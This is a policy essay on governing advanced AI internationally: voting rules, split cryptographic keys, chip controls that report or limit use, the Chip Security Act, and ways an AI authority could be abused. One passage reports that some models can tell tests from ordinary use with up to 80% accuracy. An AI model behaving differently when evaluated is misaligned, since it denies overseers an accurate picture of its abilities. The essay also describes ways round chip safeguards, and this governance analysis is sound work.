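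Voting rules determine whether an inspection goes ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections much harder to block, though no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

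Voting rules can also lower a threshold when a deadlock persists. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes such a rule in the satellite consortium's first agreements, from 1964. The United States held 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also required 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not prevent it. The United States still needed support from other members. Members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps partly because they knew what would happen if they disagreed.

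Sixty days is too long when a dangerous training run is under way. An authority could instead let a minority of members order a short halt and require more votes to extend it. With the same illustrative figures, if seven of 15 members could halt a run for three days, 13% of abusive requests and nearly all justified ones would pass. Extending the halt would take nine votes, which an abusive request would get 1.5% of the time. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar emergency rule, under which the Director-General's urgent changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. But the clause doesn't stop the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31.

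### Accuser, investigator and judge

Separating investigators from judges reduces wrongful action because a false accusation has to get past both. Suppose investigators uphold one false accusation in five, and independent judges do the same. Then only one false accusation in 25 succeeds. If each upholds nine true accusations in ten, 81% of the true ones succeed, so the separation also lets more guilty parties escape. It achieves nothing if the same government controls both offices.

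Scher and colleagues' draft gives most of these roles to its two-member Executive Council, which controls the technical body, approves challenge inspections and reviews members' attacks on suspected projects. The two Council members also supply intelligence, so each may judge accusations it made.

A simpler protection is to stop interested parties from voting. The chemical weapons treaty bars the accuser and the accused from the vote on whether to cancel an inspection. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions about settling disputes peacefully. Russia could therefore vote in 2024 to close the panel that was examining its own purchases of North Korean weapons.

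### Splitting a key

A written voting rule works only if the people who operate the controls obey it. With cryptography, the controls can require a minimum number of people to approve an action. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several holders so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to recover it.

With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

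Organisations already share control of keys. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, uses two secure buildings to store the master key for authenticating domain names. Each building has seven outside key holders, and at least three of them must take part before staff can use the key there. In February 2020 a broken safe delayed one session by several days, which shows that shared control can fail by accident. Both buildings are in the United States, whose government could seize them.

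A split key enforces a threshold without relying on officials to respect it, but it is as vulnerable to blocs as any other vote. It also protects a secret only until the holders combine their shares. Whoever controls the computer where they do this may be able to copy the secret.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

The most ambitious technical proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks, and can limit, what the chip does. The power to set the processor's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains how these processors could count the operations in a training run spread over many chips. Nobody has built the full system, so the report ends with a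 research plan.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines who would control the rules that chips enforce. In its basic design, all the approving states must cryptographically sign every change. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, and chips still using it then lock down, so nobody can keep using an old version. To prevent one state from refusing to sign and threatening to shut down everyone's chips, a majority of the approvers can extend the old version. With three approvers, however, any two could still refuse an extension to force the third to accept their terms. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

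The alternative is to let a set number of states change the rules without unanimity. A large enough coalition could then write a rule that slows down the type of chip one country uses, so major states would probably demand vetoes. Aarne and Petrie's most attractive safeguard is a fallback that allows small-scale computing whatever the approvers decide. They compare it to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build at first.

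They also consider chips that need a regular licence to keep running. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, a chip stops working only when all of them refuse. With five such states and the earlier probabilities, an abusive shutdown would succeed 0.24% of the time and a justified one 33%. The rule protects companies from a hostile government, but also protects a violator backed by any one of the licensing states.

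Chips that only report what they do may be safer than chips that enforce rules, because a state that secretly learns to bypass the enforcement can race ahead while the others remain bound. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, U is how much a state values winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. A state has no incentive to cheat as long as U × (1 − p) × w < 1. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a cheater would need about a 74% chance of winning. They argue that reporting keeps w close to one half, because rivals who detect cheating can respond at once. But if a state values winning twice as much as the agreement, the chance it needs falls to 56%. The model also treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, so it probably understates the temptation to cheat.

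| Device | Stage of development | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys | In use | Enough holders acting together, or whoever controls the place where they use the key |
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100 chips | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key |
| Sealed computing areas on chips | On sale | Probably a state with a good laboratory, or the manufacturer |
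| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | An operator who rewires the chips while nobody is watching |
| Rule-enforcing processors | Proposed | The signatories, or a designer who leaves a hidden flaw |

Location checks are the closest to wide use. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A delayed reply can make the chip seem further away, but not closer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a thief who extracted the key could use it to reply from another machine.

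A sealed area on a chip can check compliance without revealing data. Two governments agree on a test program, the chip runs it on a secret model inside the sealed area, and only the result comes out. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the code it ran, so both sides know nobody swapped the program. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Bandwidth limits would give inspectors less information but require less trust. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, so the chips could answer users' questions but not join a large training run.

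A government could also tamper with chips before anyone installs them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a processor, that the two processors have to agree, and that testers take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, this sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But even a few altered devices could do a lot of damage, since one may be enough to steal a model.

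In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining limits on computation with chip licences to create a "pause button". They concede that some of these measures, especially changes to hardware, are not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that developers could design and test one version of a rule-enforcing processor in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

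### One government's tracking system

The chip controls closest to becoming law are in the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether someone has diverted them, for example to China. Rehman (2026) reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, and that periodic audits would satisfy it. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could hide chips before a visit. The objection is sound, because surprise is an important part of nuclear inspections.

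The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop", and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated them on H100 chips. The companies' stronger objection is commercial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia fears losing foreign customers' trust.

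In November, negotiators were still considering the chip-tracking bill for the annual defence act. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which does not name the tracking bill. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found no mandatory kill switch in the draft it examined, whereas Foster's earlier plan, described by Reuters, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Tracking controlled only by Washington would do little to reassure other governments. An AI authority could use the same technique if several countries ran the servers and each could check the replies.

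### Forethought's distributed control

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project tries to restrain the United States by combining votes, keys and switches, but its voting rule could let the United States make major decisions alone at the start. Those decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States has 52%. Later members would buy their 23% in stages, and companies that bought shares would get no votes. If only votes that countries actually hold count, the American share at the start would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. If the total were instead fixed at 100, the United States would need nearly 15 points from others. The separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree would also stop it from deciding alone, but the draft treaty text omits that requirement.

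Six founders would also have to cooperate to unlock the model's encrypted weights. With the earlier probabilities, an abusive request would succeed 2.5% of the time and a justified one 91%, which is a good balance. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. Unless the chips themselves kept the weights sealed, American officials could wait for an authorised use and copy them. Forethought qualifies this proposal with "if technically feasible", and its treaty text contains neither the split weights nor the kill switches.

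The kill switches have the opposite weakness if any one founder can use them alone. If each of nine leaders had an independent 5% chance of misusing a switch in a given year, the project would have a 37% chance of a wrongful shutdown that year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut that chance to 7%, and requiring three would cut it to under 1%. Three allies could still stop the project if the United States tried to seize it.

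American troops could disable a shutdown switch on American soil by cutting its cable. Chips that stop working without a new licence every month would be harder to seize. If seven of the nine founders had to sign each licence, any three could shut the project down by not signing. The founders would need to trust the chips, most of which American companies design, so the allies should design the licensing processor themselves or build a second one whose output has to match.

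Forethought would also require the members to replace the arrangement within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This follows the example of Intelsat, whose permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. In the 1970s the United States still needed other countries to use the satellites. Five years after AGI it might need its partners much less, so the members should settle the permanent terms before the project trains its most powerful models.

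## An AI authority tested against the recorded abuses

A Red Notice has no effect until police act on it, and a sanctions listing depends on banks to enforce it, which gave outsiders a chance to refuse. Denmark declined to extradite Paul Watson, and European judges annulled the EU's freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets. Both refusals came late, but outsiders would have no chance to refuse an AI authority that could switch off chips remotely, because it would not need an officer, bank or judge.

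### How far the evidence carries over

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, national governments would do most of the work, including passing the laws, moving chips into declared buildings and punishing researchers. Remote deactivation is only one of the methods that the agreement's Technical Body could adopt, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that secure versions needed another two to five years of development. Until then, the evidence from Interpol and the sanctions committees applies fairly directly. Once the authority could use remote deactivation, national courts would protect data centres much less, though they could still protect people, since arresting someone takes a police force. The authority would also escape the pressure from judges that helped to produce the UN's Ombudsperson.

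Uranium is easier to measure than the abilities of an AI system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) judges the IAEA and five arrangements for governing AI by standards from political theory. It gives the IAEA the top mark for accountability because the agency's inspectors can count centrifuges and analyse samples. A test of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one, and Rost cites evidence that some models can tell tests from ordinary use with up to 80% accuracy. The marks are one analyst's judgment, but these limits on testing do not depend on them. The limits also make a false accusation harder to answer, because a company accused of hiding a dangerous ability could not hand over a sample that cleared it. American, French and Swiss laboratories disagreed about nerve agent on Iraqi warheads, but they were at least looking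 for the same molecule.

Inspecting chips also reveals more about the people who use them than inspecting reactors does. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn nothing about the households that use its electricity, but a data centre's customers run their own work on its chips. An inspector looking for banned AI training may therefore find out what a hospital or a newspaper is doing.

Supporters of inspection have a good answer to the measurement problem, which is to check hardware instead of abilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Mauricio Baker argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips. Hatz also reports the objections that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and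 that nuclear history has no parallel to a trained model that someone copies and releases.

Large data centres are few and easy to notice. Scher and colleagues think that one with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those under 100 to be quite difficult to find. The agreement they propose would cover any cluster of more than 16 chips. Inspectors could therefore settle an accusation about a large data centre within days or weeks, but an accusation about thirty chips in a basement could remain open indefinitely.

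Governments would also keep their armies. A country that believed the authority had turned against it could expel the inspectors, as Iraq did, and dare the other members to respond. This protects China or the United States much better than it protects Ghana, and it does nothing for a citizen whose own government is the abuser.

Scher and colleagues support many articles of their draft agreement by citing older treaties with similar provisions. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it works. Checking the draft against past abuses is a harder test. The draft leaves many details to annexes, so negotiators could still fill some of the gaps described below.

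### A false accusation against an exiled researcher

A member government could accuse an engineer who fled abroad of teaching a prohibited training method, which Article VIII forbids. It would not need a warrant, and the Technical Body would pass the accusation to Washington and Beijing. Article IX lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers and lets the Technical Body monitor where they work. The engineer would have no right to see the accusation and could not complain under Article XI, because only governments can.

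Under the draft, the engineer's "home state" may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but the term is not defined. If it means the country of citizenship, an official from the government that the engineer fled could sit in the room and learn where the engineer lives and works. Russia sought this kind of information about its critics through Interpol messages.

The draft leaves punishment to each country, so the country where the engineer now lives would have to bring charges under its own law, and its courts could reject them. This protection exists because the authority would have no police, but it would not stop an employer from dismissing the engineer after a visit from foreign officials.

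An independent reviewer could read the accusation before the Technical Body sent it on. The UN's Ombudsperson, whose recommendations the sanctions committee has consistently followed, has the best record of any comparable office. But the Ombudsperson reviews names only after the committee has listed them, so its record is better evidence for independent review than for quick review. The number of cases might stay manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models.

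### A rival's supplier shut out of the market

The draft has no list of banned firms, but it gives the United States and China an easier way to ruin a firm. The Technical Body must authorise every sale of AI chips and approve every movement of them. Sales between members carry a presumption of approval, but either country can use its Council seat to veto any decision of the Technical Body, without having to respect the presumption or give a reason.

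China could therefore punish a South Korean company that supplies American data centres by vetoing its shipments one at a time and withholding the consent the company needs to buy new machines. Article VI also halts production at any chip factory that the Technical Body cannot track, until the body declares the tracking acceptable. A veto of that declaration would keep production halted.

Members of an AI authority could hold up chip sales much as Security Council members held up Iraq's imports. Those holds fell after the Council published a technical list of goods to review and let everything else through. The authority could likewise publish a specification for each class of chip and let sales go ahead after a deadline unless a member published a technical objection. Some smugglers would then get chips through before inspectors had traced the real buyer. The deadline would also need to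 be backed by an open vote, because China blocked the UN sanctions listing of Masood Azhar for years despite the time limit on holds.

### Inspection data and intelligence agencies

American technicians had to hide their antennas from the UN's inspectors in Iraq. Article X would make such concealment unnecessary, because it requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives.

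Other provisions conflict with this one. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they may give the Council only information relevant to the agreement. The Technical Body must also keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. An engineer in Shanghai who reported a secret Chinese project could not know whether officials would follow the secrecy rule or the rule that gives Beijing every report.

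Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They also describe a principle that could reduce such leaks. Intelligence agencies that share information often forbid the recipient to pass it on without the supplier's permission. If the agreement gave inspected countries the same right, the Technical Body would need France's consent to send a French company's training code to Washington.

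The rule that inspectors may receive intelligence but not trade it protected the UN's second Iraq inspectorate fairly well, though its inspections lasted less than four months. If Washington and Beijing insisted on seeing the data, their experts could examine it together on site.

### A Director-General forced out

No single government could dismiss the Director-General, because the Council acts by consensus. In this respect the draft would protect its director better than the chemical weapons inspectorate protected José Bustani.

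A leading power would have other means of pressure. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, so if the United States and China split it equally, either could withhold half. That is more than twice the American share that worried delegates in Bustani's case. Either power could also veto the Technical Body's decisions until the director gave way. The director's four-year term is renewable once, and renewal would need the consent of both governments. Acting together, the two governments could also recall the director immediately, without giving a reason or holding a hearing.

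The shared dues and two-thirds vote in the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would make it harder to cut off the director's funding, but would let a large enough bloc remove the director over either superpower's objections.

Article XIII gives the director one useful defence, the power to share detailed information with the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A director under pressure to ignore a violation could use this power to publish the evidence, but the draft does not make clear whether a Council member could veto that decision.

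The best-supported safeguard is a single term, which made judges at the European Court of Human Rights less inclined to favour their own countries. The evidence for legal remedies is weaker, because the tribunal in Bustani's case ruled after he had been replaced. A hearing before dismissal would come in time to protect the director. It would also keep an incompetent director in office longer, but a deputy could take urgent decisions during the hearing.

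### A leading power that refuses inspection

Suppose China has credible evidence of a secret training project at an American military data centre and requests a challenge inspection. The Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States could block it. China could then file a complaint under Article XI. The United States would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days, but the Council could not find a violation without American agreement. Article VII requires operators to switch off chips that the Technical Body cannot verify, but the United States could veto that assessment too.

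China's only remaining option would be Article XII, which lets any member sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort. Its leaders would probably either accept the refusal to allow an inspection, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement, or risk a war between nuclear powers.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection proceeds unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused cannot vote. This rule would close the gap in theory, but no government used it in the convention's first 25 years. Treaties between Washington and Moscow are better evidence that strong states will admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, and that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. Each side had a reason to keep its sites open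 because the other could close its own in response. An AI agreement could use the same incentive if American and Chinese inspectors had identical rights in each other's military data centres. The draft allows less intrusive checks there.

Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, a pair of switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips. They suggest the switches as a deterrent to leaving the agreement, and the same threat could equally deter a refusal to admit inspectors. A switch would give China a response short of bombing, but a government could also use one for blackmail, and no existing treaty has tested anything similar.

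### Safeguards for each abuse

| Route of abuse | Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Cost in speed or secrecy | Gap in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation against a researcher | An independent reviewer reads the file before anyone circulates the name | Strong for independent review, from the UN Ombudsperson; none for review this early | Some delay; governments must show the reviewer their intelligence | No reviewer, no notice to the accused, and only governments may complain |
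| Rival's supplier shut out | Published technical criteria, with approval by default after a deadline | Fairly strong, from the 2002 reform of Iraq's imports | Some smuggled chips get through | Either Council member can veto any sale without giving a reason |
| Inspection data passed to spies | Inspectors receive intelligence but do not trade it; joint analysis on site | Moderate, from a few months of inspections in Iraq | Each power must trust findings without keeping the data | The Technical Body must give Washington and Beijing everything |
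| Director-General forced out | Single term; hearing before dismissal; limit on each member's dues | Strong for single terms, from European judges; weak for later legal remedies | A poor director stays longer | Renewable term, recall without a reason, and only two governments paying |
| Leading power refuses inspection | Inspection proceeds unless a large majority stops it; the accused cannot vote | Untested for challenge inspections; good for reciprocal visits between Washington and Moscow | Military sites have less time to hide legitimate secrets | The accused power can veto both the inspection and any finding against it |

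The Council could remove any of these safeguards later, because it can amend the agreement without other members' consent. The safeguards would last longer if changing them also required the approval of, say, two-thirds of all members. The training limits may need to change quickly, so they could stay under the Council's control.

### The dispute over a global monopoly

Every safeguard in the table assumes that someone outside the authority can make it obey. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that enforcing a worldwide pause would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely, and counts such tyranny as an existential risk in itself.

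This fear has some basis because the draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once research on controlling AI has succeeded for years and experts agree on the methods. But the Council would have to consent, so either government could keep the limits in place by refusing. Nobody could prove that government wrong, because tests cannot show that a system lacks dangerous abilities. A conference of members would review the agreement every three years but could not change it.

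World government could also emerge without a ban. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a note from the research group Forethought, describes how the first project to build AGI might become one. The project's governing board would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is likely enough to plan for, but they do not predict it, because it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how few groups control it.

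MacAskill and Hadshar want several democracies to share control of such a project. In their simplified model, each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to cooperate, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' choices are independent. A reader commenting on the note warns about failures that affect several countries at once. If a shared crisis had a 5% chance of turning all four leaders authoritarian, the total risk would be slightly over 5%, about thirty times as high. The model also counts only countries whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs, and in Forethought's own plan the United States could take ordinary decisions alone.

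MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge another drawback of sharing control. Other countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. This would be much harder against a coalition that had greater military power and included every important supplier. So although a broad coalition is less likely to fall to one autocrat, outsiders could do less about it if it did. Countries left out might also steal the model or attack before the project succeeded. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer them benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, but a guarantee from a body that nobody could resist would be hard to believe.

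Overseers would face a further problem if the authority relied on AI far more capable than they were. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that checks that normally work separately would then weaken together, because courts, legislatures and auditors all need to understand what they are reviewing. Better institutions could limit such an authority's scope and make it more resilient, but Rost thinks they could not make its reasons understandable to the public or free people from domination. He thinks both problems need new political theory. If he is right, dividing inspection and punishment between two bodies would achieve little when both depended on the same AI to interpret the evidence.

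People who fear an unregulated race reply that critics compare the authority with a safe world that is not an available alternative. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks critics who consider loss of control very unlikely what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. It argues that in some realistic scenarios, everyone dies or loses all power unless developers slow down. The companies' current power is also hard to challenge. Rost's comparison of six arrangements gives the leading developers' voluntary commitments the lowest mark for freedom from domination and places the IAEA one step higher.

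Sources also disagree about how much force a ban would need. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments came to agree, the authority would need little coercion. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects that some governments might not agree and calls for strict enforcement. A ban that most governments wanted would give the authority fewer reasons to build the powers that critics fear.

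McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, put their trust in continued American leadership in AI instead of a global authority. Their approach leaves other countries dependent on American restraint. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right about how quickly power could concentrate, it might also produce a world government run by one country.

In 1946 the United States proposed a similar monopoly, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports an argument that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This suggests that China would reject an AI monopoly that locked in an American lead. Rivals of similar strength might agree more easily, but at other countries'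 expense. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that let both keep their nuclear weapons. Rivalry between the United States and China might stop either from seizing the authority, but it would not protect a third country from the two acting together.

A narrower monopoly might be easier to check. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that can do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Governments, courts and journalists could then use capable AI of their own to examine the authority's claims, which would partly answer Rost's concern about overseers who cannot follow the evidence. The series describes the proposal's technical feasibility as uncertain, because developers would have to make models good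 at forecasting but not at AI research.
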